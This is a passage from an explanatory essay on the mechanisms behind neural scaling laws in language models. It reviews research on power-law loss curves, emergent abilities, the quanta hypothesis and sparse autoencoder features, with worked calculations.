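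A second test uses a separate learning curve for each context length $n$. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss by $n^\gamma$ and dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ should make all the curves coincide. The curves lined up well on both datasets, except that those for a Llama-style transformer on TinyStories lined up best with a $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7. Using 0.65 in the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, yet the measured loss still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

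The experiments used contexts of at most 512 tokens, and even the largest datasets supported a horizon of only a few tens of tokens. For WikiText, the estimate of $\gamma$ comes from just three context lengths. The estimate of $\beta$ uses only distances of up to 32 tokens, because the correlations follow a different slope beyond that. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. If the TinyStories rule held at that scale, 10,000 times more data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 5,600, but nobody has tested whether it does.

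Another problem is that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both $\gamma$ and the observed exponent to raw losses, without subtracting the floor $H_\infty$. This omission lowers both the predicted and observed exponents, so we can't tell from their agreement how large the effect is.

The derivation doesn't need skills, a smooth surface or memorization, but its arithmetic closely resembles that of the quanta model. The $n$-th place back in the text lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(\gamma+1)}$ and becomes learnable once $D$ reaches a threshold proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. For the $n$-th quantum, these quantities are $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and $n^{\alpha+1}$, because a single frequency determines both its benefit and the data it needs. If a single frequency determined both here, the exponent on TinyStories would be $\gamma/(\gamma+1)$, or 0.245, which is too high. Measuring the two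 quantities separately gives a better estimate.

This result adds a cause without refuting the other accounts, since it does not explain why $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have the values they do. A Zipf distribution may be part of the reason. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a toy model by Łukasz Dębowski in which Zipf-distributed tokens can make the next-token loss decay as a power law, though they consider the model highly stylized.

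### A one-third law for training time

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive a power law in training time from softmax, the last step of a language model's computation. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. To be nearly certain of one token, the model has to score it far above the rest.

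In their toy model, a student network with a single layer learns to imitate a teacher of the same form. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the student's scores and $\sigma^*$ the spread of the teacher's. In simulations that started from very small parameters, the student soon pointed in roughly the right direction, and afterwards mostly $\sigma$ grew. If $\sigma$ is large but still far below $\sigma^*$, the student is uncertain only when its two highest scores are close together. The share of such examples is proportional to $1/\sigma$, and so is the loss. Gradient descent increases $\sigma$ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, so with a constant $c$,

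$$L \approx \frac{c}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{d\sigma}{d\tau} \propto \frac{c}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma \propto \tau^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

where $\tau$ is the running sum of the learning rates. Halving the excess loss takes 8 times as much training. The derivation assumes nothing about the data except that the right probabilities are peaked, meaning concentrated on a few tokens.

Liu and colleagues trained students with 32 inputs and 128 possible outputs while varying the teacher's spread from about 0.6 to 600. When the teacher's probabilities were nearly even, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were sharply peaked, it followed a power law with an exponent near 1/3, and $\sigma$ grew with an exponent of 0.38. With weight decay, the loss in some runs still fell with an exponent of 1/3 although $\sigma$ hardly grew. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the student's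 parameters slowly rotating towards the teacher's, which the derivation above doesn't cover. They also report that the Pythia models' predictions are peaked enough for the law to apply and that the models' loss follows it.

### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore combine the one-third law with the inverse-width law and a third law, according to which layers that each correct the same prediction independently leave an error proportional to $1/\ell$. The full formula is

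$$L = L_\infty + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

This formula underlies their claim that the exponents don't depend on the data. If changes in data or architecture affect only the coefficients, the intrinsic dimension of text and the frequencies of skills have no effect on the slope of a language model's loss curve, and the three accounts would describe, at most, its height. Under this formula, the excess loss falls as compute to the power $-1/6$ when model size and data grow in the best proportion, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times as much compute.

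The formula fits several model families reasonably well. It also implies that the ratio of width to depth should hardly matter near its optimum, in line with Kaplan's measurements. Liu and Gore estimate the best ratio for Chinchilla at about 64, and any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the excess loss by less than 5%. The width and depth terms have weaker support than the time term. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to the final losses of six models. In the Farseer family, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so the data can't separate their effects.

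Other measurements don't fit a single set of exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's data separately for each model size, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Their own small transformers trained on web text had mean data exponents between 0.36 and 0.55. The random graphs gave a much wider range, but they aren't a fair test because a walker with 13 equally likely moves doesn't produce peaked probabilities.

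Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents between 0.14 and 0.19, which are further from 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that such low values belong to an early stage of training, when predictions are still fairly even and the exponent depends on the data. The difference may also arise because Cagnetta and colleagues didn't subtract a floor from the loss, and because they trained repeatedly on limited text, whereas the one-third law describes training on practically unlimited data.

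That second difference affects Liu and Gore's view that, once the text is varied enough, pretraining may be limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of distinct text. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more text still helped substantially at 400 million tokens, even with a well-tuned number of passes, so any point beyond which only steps matter lies above that scale.

Liu and Gore also predict that looped transformers, which run some of their layers more than once, will have the usual exponents if the underlying mechanisms stay the same. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence on whether changes to a model or its training alter the exponents. In one study it cites, a looped model's loss fell more steeply with compute than that of an unlooped model with nearly the same number of parameters and the same compute per token. The two models also differed in width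 and attention design, so looping may not be the cause. In another, on networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the symmetries of the task changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Wang also cites work in which changing the optimizer acted like changing the amount of resources and left the exponents fixed. *Coupled Scaling* is mainly a theoretical framework, so the evidence comes from the studies it cites. Together they make it unlikely that the exponents are the same for all networks and tasks, but ordinary transformers trained on text could still have similar exponents.

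## Are skills learned in jumps or gradually?

The quanta model predicts that the loss on a single example stays flat and then drops suddenly, while the manifold account predicts gradual improvement on all examples. Because the average loss looks smooth in both cases, researchers have looked for jumps in whole abilities, in the loss on single tokens, and inside networks as they train.

### Induction heads and emergent abilities

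One of the best-documented jumps happens within a single training run, when a transformer forms induction heads. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has introduced Marlowe Finch and the word "Marlowe" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Finch", even if the name never occurred in the training data.

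Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text, form within a short stretch early in training. During that stretch, models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the otherwise smooth loss curve has a small visible bump. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the one before it. Neither head can continue a pattern alone, which may be why the ability appears suddenly.

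Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described jumps between models of different sizes. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. Models perform at chance on such tasks up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

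### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the loss $\ell$ on each token falls smoothly with model size, as a power law with exponent 0.5. The model gives each correct token a probability of $e^{-\ell}$. If a test awards a point only when all ten tokens are right, the chance of a point is

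$$\left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{10} = e^{-10\,\ell}$$

| Parameters | Loss per token (nats) | Probability of each correct token | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.16 | 4% | practically 0 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 0.32 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 97% | 73% |
| 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 1,000 such questions, the two smallest models would most likely score zero, so the ability would seem to appear somewhere between 100 million and a billion parameters, even though the model improves by the same factor at every step.

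Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore scored the same outputs with metrics that give partial credit. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models then got a steadily larger share of the digits right in addition problems. The group also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. That survey disputes the group's conclusion, because tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation still showed sudden jumps.

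A smooth change in probability can also hide a jump. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. Once it learns to spread its probability evenly over just the four option letters, the loss falls to 1.4 nats, although it still can't answer the question. Other mechanisms might then lower the loss a little more, perhaps by ruling out an implausible option. Most of the loss has already gone by the time the mechanism that works out the answer forms.

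In a reply to Schaeffer's group, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a metric for multiple-choice questions should measure how well a model tells right options from wrong ones. The probability of the right option alone doesn't do this, because it also rises when all four options become more likely.

They raise a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, and a model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model learning anything about the questions.

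Du's group concludes that some abilities appear at a tipping point in the pretraining loss, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a lower pretraining loss have and models with a higher loss lack.

The objection by Schaeffer's group shows that a jump in a test score is weak evidence for a jump in learning. It doesn't show that learning is gradual, because several mechanisms that each formed suddenly can add up to a smooth curve for the right answer. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the loss on much smaller pieces of behaviour.

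### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens, the smallest unit available. The Pythia measurements behind their exponent of 0.083 included the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million test tokens.

The curves for individual tokens varied widely. On some tokens the loss stayed high through several model sizes and then dropped sharply between two neighbouring ones. More often it fell at several sizes. If the quanta hypothesis is true, tokens with one sharp drop are monogenic and tokens with gradual progress are polygenic. Michaud and colleagues borrowed these terms from genetics, where a single gene causes cystic fibrosis but many genes influence most traits.

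But these labels can fit any curve. A sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, and a staircase with enough small steps can match any declining curve as closely as we like. The same flexibility applies to whole tasks. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, models improve steadily with scale on some tasks and suddenly on others. Michaud and colleagues explain steady improvement by quanta spread widely along the list, and sudden improvement by a single quantum or several that lie close together. They acknowledge that it could be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tasks depend on many hidden discrete parts.

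The sharp drops aren't conclusive either. Neighbouring Pythia models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so gradual improvement on a token over a doubling in size can look like a jump. Chance also plays a part, because each model was trained only once, and two runs that differ only in their random starting values can do well on different tokens. If random variation produced a convincing drop on only one token in 10,000, a search through 10 million tokens would still find a thousand such drops.

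The quanta hypothesis does make testable predictions, though. A real jump should recur at about the same scale in a second training run, and tokens that need the same quantum should improve together.

### Repeating the runs with different seeds

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2023 that training several models of each size, with different random seeds, would better test whether the jumps are real. In 2026, Michaud reported comparing several seeds and finding that many of the apparent jumps became partial progress, though some remained.

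Even if some skills are discrete, many of the jumps should fade in new runs. These tokens drew attention because their curves were unusually sharp in one set of runs, so part of that sharpness was probably luck. Jumps that reappear are better evidence than the original ones, since chance alone shouldn't produce the same drop in the same place again.

Partial progress is harder to interpret. Suppose the loss on a token is 4 nats in small models, 0 in large ones, and 2 on average across six runs at a medium size. All six runs may have a loss of about 2, which would mean that each network has half learned to predict the token. Or three runs may have a loss of 4 and three a loss of 0, which would mean that the skill is all-or-nothing and that which medium-sized networks learn it depends on chance. The second case would fit the quanta hypothesis well, although it would contradict the assumption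 that networks always learn quanta in the same order. The test has to compare individual runs because the average is the same in both cases.

The check with several seeds therefore weakens the claim that sharp drops are common in language models. It doesn't show whether the gradual cases consist of smaller jumps.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Learning may be gradual even when the loss drops suddenly. The clearest case is sparse parity, where a network must learn the parity of $k$ bits out of $n$. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of neural networks on this task and saw long plateaus in the loss followed by abrupt drops. The number of training steps the networks needed grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$.

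Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes gradual progress during the plateau, even though the plateau lasts about as long as it would take to find the right set of bits by trying sets at random. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient on the relevant bits differs slightly from the gradient on the others, so each training step strengthens the right connections a little, long before the network's answers are better than guesses. Their measure of how closely the weights resemble the solution improves throughout the plateau. Ren and colleagues' student network makes the same kind of hidden progress.

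Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in transformers. They trained models with different amounts of compute on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. For each amount, they kept the model with the lowest validation loss. On six of the ten tasks, this loss barely moved or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped rapidly. On addition, it stayed roughly constant and then fell almost to zero.

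Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned the intermediate results of the standard algorithm, such as the carry bit in addition, before the loss dropped. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's activations, and compared them with probes on a network with random weights. In several tasks the probes could predict some intermediate results while the loss was still stagnant. The researchers call these quiet features.

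A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, so they also removed the direction the probe had found and measured the damage. As a control, they removed a random direction instead.

| Task | Feature removed | Test loss, nothing removed | Test loss, feature removed | Test loss, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry bit | 0.0000000008 | 0.031 | 0.0000000008 |
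| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000009 |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.0000000001 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry bit | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first graph search | queue of vertices to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Most of the removals did far more damage than the control, so the trained models depend on these features. The evidence that the quiet phase builds the final solution piece by piece is less complete. Many quiet features became harder to read again after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that models with the most computing power may represent the task differently. Some features also appeared at the same time as features they should depend on.

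In light of these studies, a skill may appear suddenly in the network's answers but develop gradually in its weights. The quanta model requires only that the loss jump, which can happen even when the network builds a solution gradually, because the parts of the solution are useless on their own.

### Jumps that the average hides

Whether a partly learned skill shows up in the loss depends on how its parts combine. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) built a task to demonstrate this in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. Each answer was the NAND of two parities, one used by a single subtask and one shared between subtasks. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

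A network that knows only one of the two parities can answer half of the cases. If the parity it knows is 0, the answer must be 1. If it is 1, the answer depends entirely on the other parity and the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is half a bit. Minniti and colleagues saw this in training. The loss on one of the 32 combined subtasks fell to almost exactly half a bit, paused there, and then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared parity. If the quanta of a polygenic example are discrete, its loss should show this kind of plateau, at a height the theory predicts. If the task had combined the two parities by adding them, as sparse parity does with its bits, knowing one would not have helped and the plateau would have stayed at 1 bit.

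In a simpler version with 64 independent two-bit parities, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply, and networks mostly learned common subtasks first. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop for the median subtask. In the combined tasks, frequency didn't always determine the order. When queries for the combined answers were about as common as queries for their parts, networks learned the parts first. When queries for the combined answers were five times as common, networks learned most of those answers first, which suggests that they learned direct shortcuts instead of reusing the parts. Minniti and colleagues therefore model the time needed to learn a quantum as proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often it is used.

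They also trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". From its training history they extracted 13 candidate quanta. Three formed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others formed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. They built a smaller model from these parts, and it agreed with the transformer on 84.7% of predictions. The method assumes that each example either uses a quantum or doesn't, so the experiment can't test that part of the hypothesis. But the method doesn't assume when each quantum forms, and the resulting curve still looked like a staircase.

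Number names follow a short set of rules. For ordinary text, the closest evidence comes from Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They tried to separate the contributions of different skills to the loss on a single token, which is what the idea of polygenic tokens requires. Their method, POLCA, relies on the fact that training moves the parameters in many directions at once:

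1. At regular checkpoints, they find the directions in parameter space in which the loss curves most strongly.
2. For every token and every direction, they estimate how much of the change in the token's loss came from movement in that direction. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the token's loss in that direction times the distance moved.
3. They add up these changes over training, which gives each token one loss curve per direction, and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

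They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the position of the digit in the answer, but not by whether the sum involved a carry. The highest share of carries in any group was 51%, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. Carrying therefore left a distinct trace in the training history that did not show up in each token's ordinary loss.

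They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved quickly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

This supports the idea that a smooth curve for a token can contain separate parts with different timing, but it is weaker evidence that the parts arrive in jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve's slope changes most, and every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. In the addition experiment, they counted a breakthrough as hidden if this point came after the average loss had levelled off. This was true of 36% of the groups found with POLCA and none of those found with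 the ordinary loss. These figures therefore measure when tokens improve, not how abruptly. For each direction, they also discarded tokens whose loss rose, which on average made up more than half of the Wikipedia sample, and outliers that fitted no group. They consider the best choice of directions an open question, since one direction may mix several skills.

### Does the power law need jumps?

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and Michaud now distinguishes a "weak quanta hypothesis" from the original one. The original can be weakened by supposing that networks learn only some things in jumps, or that they learn a set of separate skills but acquire each one gradually.

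The list of skills can produce a power law without any jumps. Suppose that after $S$ training steps the share of the loss that remains on skill $k$ is $g(p_kS)$, where $g$ is any curve that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, we can measure the rank in units that grow with training, $x = k/S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and replace the sum over skills with an integral:

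$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_k p_k\,g(p_kS) \;\propto\; S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\int_0^\infty x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,g\!\left(x^{-(\alpha+1)}\right)dx$$

The integral doesn't depend on $S$, so as long as it is finite, the exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ whatever the shape of $g$. A sudden drop gives the quanta model, an S-curve gives Nam and colleagues' model, and an exponential decline gives Hutter's formula. The integral is finite if the loss on each skill falls faster than the total loss. At $\alpha = 0.35$, the total loss falls as about $S^{-0.26}$, so the loss on each skill could fall as slowly as $S^{-0.3}$ without changing the exponent.

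The scaling law can thus still be derived if skills are learned gradually, and gradual learning fits the partial progress in the Pythia models and the hidden progress in parity learning. But it does not explain why abilities should emerge suddenly. It also resembles the behavior of a fixed-feature learner, which picks up components gradually in order of strength, so showing that gradually learned skills are separate things would require other evidence.

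If only some skills are discrete, the theory can still explain induction heads and the jumps that persist across random seeds. But it explains the scaling law only if the discrete skills account for most of the excess loss, and nobody has measured their share in a language model. The strongest evidence for discrete learning comes from parities, arithmetic and number names, where researchers knew in advance which parts a solution needed, whereas in ordinary text they have to find the parts first.

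## Do language models contain discrete parts or continuous shapes?

The parts that researchers find in a trained language model depend partly on their method. Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to find such parts by grouping tokens according to which of the model's parameters matter for predicting them.

### Clustering tokens by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on one token lists how much that loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, the same parameters should matter in similar ways, and the two gradients should point in similar directions. The method has three steps:

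1. Michaud and colleagues took the smallest Pythia model, because the computation is too expensive for larger ones.
2. They chose 10,000 test tokens on which the loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that the model gave the right token a probability above 90%. They expected such tokens to depend more often on a single quantum. They left out tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text, which are very common and clustered badly.
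3. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and ran a standard algorithm that divides the tokens into a chosen number of clusters. With 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 tokens.

In one cluster, the model predicts the next number in a numbered list. The correct number varies, so the cluster can't just reflect a shared output. In another, the model predicts a line break in text with lines of a fixed width. Most clusters involve a single predicted token, but usually for a coherent reason. For example, a model trained on simple stories had a cluster for the comma after opening phrases such as "All of a sudden".

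These clusters suggest that the model handles different kinds of prediction with different parameters. They don't show that the kinds are discrete, because an algorithm set to produce 400 clusters returns 400 even if the gradients vary continuously.

### What the cluster sizes can test

The quanta model also predicts that if use frequencies fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, cluster sizes should fall with rank in the same way. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of $-1.08$ on log-log axes. Michaud and colleagues didn't know the right number of clusters, so they plotted the sizes for many choices and measured the slope of the curves' outer envelope, which was $-1.24$ between ranks 100 and 1,000.

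The estimated uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two slopes agree within the error. The test is weak, though, because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss takes about 34 million times as many parameters if $\alpha$ is 0.04, and about 5 times as many if it is 0.44. The range also includes Kaplan's exponent, Chinchilla's and the proposed universal value of 1/3.

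The method was also inaccurate on multitask sparse parity, where Michaud and colleagues knew the true slope. They had set it to $-1.4$, but the clusters gave about $-1.1$. If the error for language were the same size and in the same direction, the true slope would be near $-1.54$.

I think the larger problem is that word frequencies alone could produce a slope near $-1$. Most clusters contain predictions of a single token, so their sizes partly reflect how common each token is. The frequency of the $k$th most common word falls roughly as $1/k$, whether or not networks learn skills. The sample also contains only tokens that a very small model already predicts well, so it leaves out most of the rare skills that larger models would learn next.

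### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

Most of the work on finding parts looks at activations instead of gradients. Superposition makes this difficult, because no single unit corresponds to a single feature. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

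$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of dictionary entries, $v_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires, which is zero for most entries on any given token. Training adjusts $b$, $c_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$ to minimize

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|v_i\|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with total firing strength, so the autoencoder lowers its loss by reconstructing each activation from few entries.

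*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. Many entries had clear meanings. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Some entries look more like skills than topics. One fired on the names of computer functions that add two numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this entry to fire strongly while the model read code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave 3 as the output and said the function returned a sum.

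An entry that a model uses in this way could plausibly be a quantum. However, the average token activated up to 300 entries. Some of these may help predict only later tokens, but if even a few dozen affect a typical prediction, nearly every token is polygenic. The dictionary also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

### Larger dictionaries contain rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and checked which concepts had their own entry. Chemical elements are a convenient test because the complete list is known and their names differ greatly in how often they appear in text. The smallest dictionary had entries for the commonly mentioned elements, and larger ones added rarer elements.

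The threshold was fairly regular. A concept had about an even chance of having its own entry if its frequency in the training data was a little below one divided by the number of live entries. A live entry is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary entries | Share that never fired | Live entries | Approximate frequency threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
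| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live entries.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses the case where each feature is either present or absent and one dictionary entry is enough to represent it. Representing feature $i$ then lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's frequency, so an autoencoder with $M$ entries does best by representing the $M$ most common features. If the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, its excess loss falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, by the same sum as in the quanta model. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss of their autoencoders fell roughly as a power law in computing power.

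The order in which dictionaries pick up concepts is therefore good evidence that the concepts in a model's activations have a long tail of frequencies. It is much weaker evidence about how the language model learned them. Claude 3 Sonnet was already trained when Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries, and it may have represented all the chemical elements from the start of the experiment. Only the dictionaries were learning, and they picked up frequent concepts first, as almost any learner that minimizes an average error would.

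### Entries that split

Larger dictionaries also have separate entries for things that smaller ones group together, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had an entry for tourist attractions, which fired on the Eiffel Tower, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel. The largest had an entry almost entirely for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its close neighbours included entries for other places in San Francisco.

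Splitting makes it hard to treat the entries as the model's parts. If a model had a fixed list of parts, a dictionary longer than the list should contain each part once and have entries to spare. The many dead entries in the largest dictionary are weak evidence of such a list, because Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce their number. The number of live entries also more than quadrupled between the second dictionary and the third, so the search hadn't reached the end of a list.

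A defender of quanta could say that the splits reveal real structure, since a model might have one part for tourist attractions in general and another for the bridge, and use both. But if concepts form a tree like this, the number of parts depends on how far down the tree we count. The frequencies change too, because each split replaces one common entry with several rarer ones. An exponent estimated from a dictionary's frequencies can therefore depend on the dictionary's size as well as on the model.

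### Circles and curves

Splitting might also happen because some features are continuous shapes rather than separate items. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order in several language models. The months form a circle too. These circles are feature manifolds, which are shapes in activation space along which a network represents a quantity.

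A circle suits the days of the week because counting forward from Sunday leads back to Monday. When models solved problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, changing an activation's position on the circle changed the answer accordingly. This is evidence that the models compute with the circle and don't just happen to arrange the days that way.

Still, a week has only seven days, so a dictionary could represent the circle with one entry for each day and lose almost nothing except the order of the days. The case for a continuous shape is stronger when a quantity has many values.

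To predict a line break in fixed-width text, a model has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word fits. If the width is 80 characters and the line has 74, "cat" fits and "elephant" doesn't. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions of activation space. Some attention heads rotate this curve to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.

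A dictionary trained on the same activations describes the curve as entries that each fire over their own range of character counts. The ranges overlap, so as the line gets longer, one entry's activation falls while the next one's rises. Both descriptions are accurate, but the list of entries does not show that they are neighbouring stretches of a single curve.

Knowing when to break a line also appeared as a cluster in the smallest Pythia model. The two results come from different models, so they don't show that one network has both the cluster and the curve, but they are compatible. The cluster of gradients shows that some predictions share a mechanism, and the curve describes what that mechanism may look like. Line breaking could be one item on a list of skills even though the network carries it out with a continuous quantity. In that case, a network could probably learn the skill partially,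 because a coarse version of the curve would predict some line breaks correctly and miss others.

A curve of this kind does not necessarily change the scaling law. Under the $4/d$ rule, a curve has an exponent of 4, so ten times the capacity would cut the error by a factor of 10,000. The network would quickly get almost all of the gain from one such skill and move on to the next, and the overall slope would depend on how often each skill is needed, as in Brill's model when clusters are easy to fit. Low-dimensional shapes inside a network are therefore compatible with a long tail as the cause of the power law, but they are evidence against the assumption that each skill is learned all at once.

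### Spending a dictionary on one shape

Feature manifolds can also distort a dictionary's count of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added entries, even though two dimensions are enough to describe the whole circle. As the dictionary grew, each entry covered a shorter arc.

Extra entries help because they let the autoencoder describe each point with less total firing strength, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that the entries are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and that each point is an exact combination of its two nearest entries. The penalty is then lowest when a point lies exactly on one entry. Averaged over the circle, it is 27% above this minimum with 4 entries, 5.5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. The reconstruction is exact in all three cases, so the extra entries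 don't make it more accurate.

On a circle this gain runs out after a few dozen entries. If it lasted longer, an autoencoder could lower its loss more by tiling one common shape than by representing a rare feature for the first time. Suppose that the loss on a shape falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ entries, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Using the calculation Brill had used to divide a network's capacity between clusters, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath showed that whether the autoencoder favors tiling common shapes or representing rare features depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $\alpha$.

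| | $\beta > \alpha$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss falls as | $M^{-\alpha}$ | $M^{-\beta}$ |
| Number of features found grows as | $M$ | $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Effect of ten times more entries | ten times as many features | fewer than ten times as many features |

A single manifold can cause an autoencoder to find far fewer features than it has entries. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all others were discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$. An autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

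We can roughly check this number, because the last entry on the shape must lower the loss by as much as the first entry on the rarest feature found. If we scale frequencies so that the most common feature has frequency 1, the gain from one more entry on the shape is $\beta n^{-(\beta+1)}$, and the gain from representing feature number $k$ is $k^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 100 million entries, the two gains are equal when about 97 million entries lie on the shape and about 2.9 million cover other features.

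Whether real dictionaries do this depends on the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is well known. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath tried two ways to estimate $\alpha$:

- They sorted the entries of two published dictionaries for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000 the slopes were $-0.74$ and $-0.57$, which they took to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a slip. In their model the slope is $-(\alpha+1)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model excludes.
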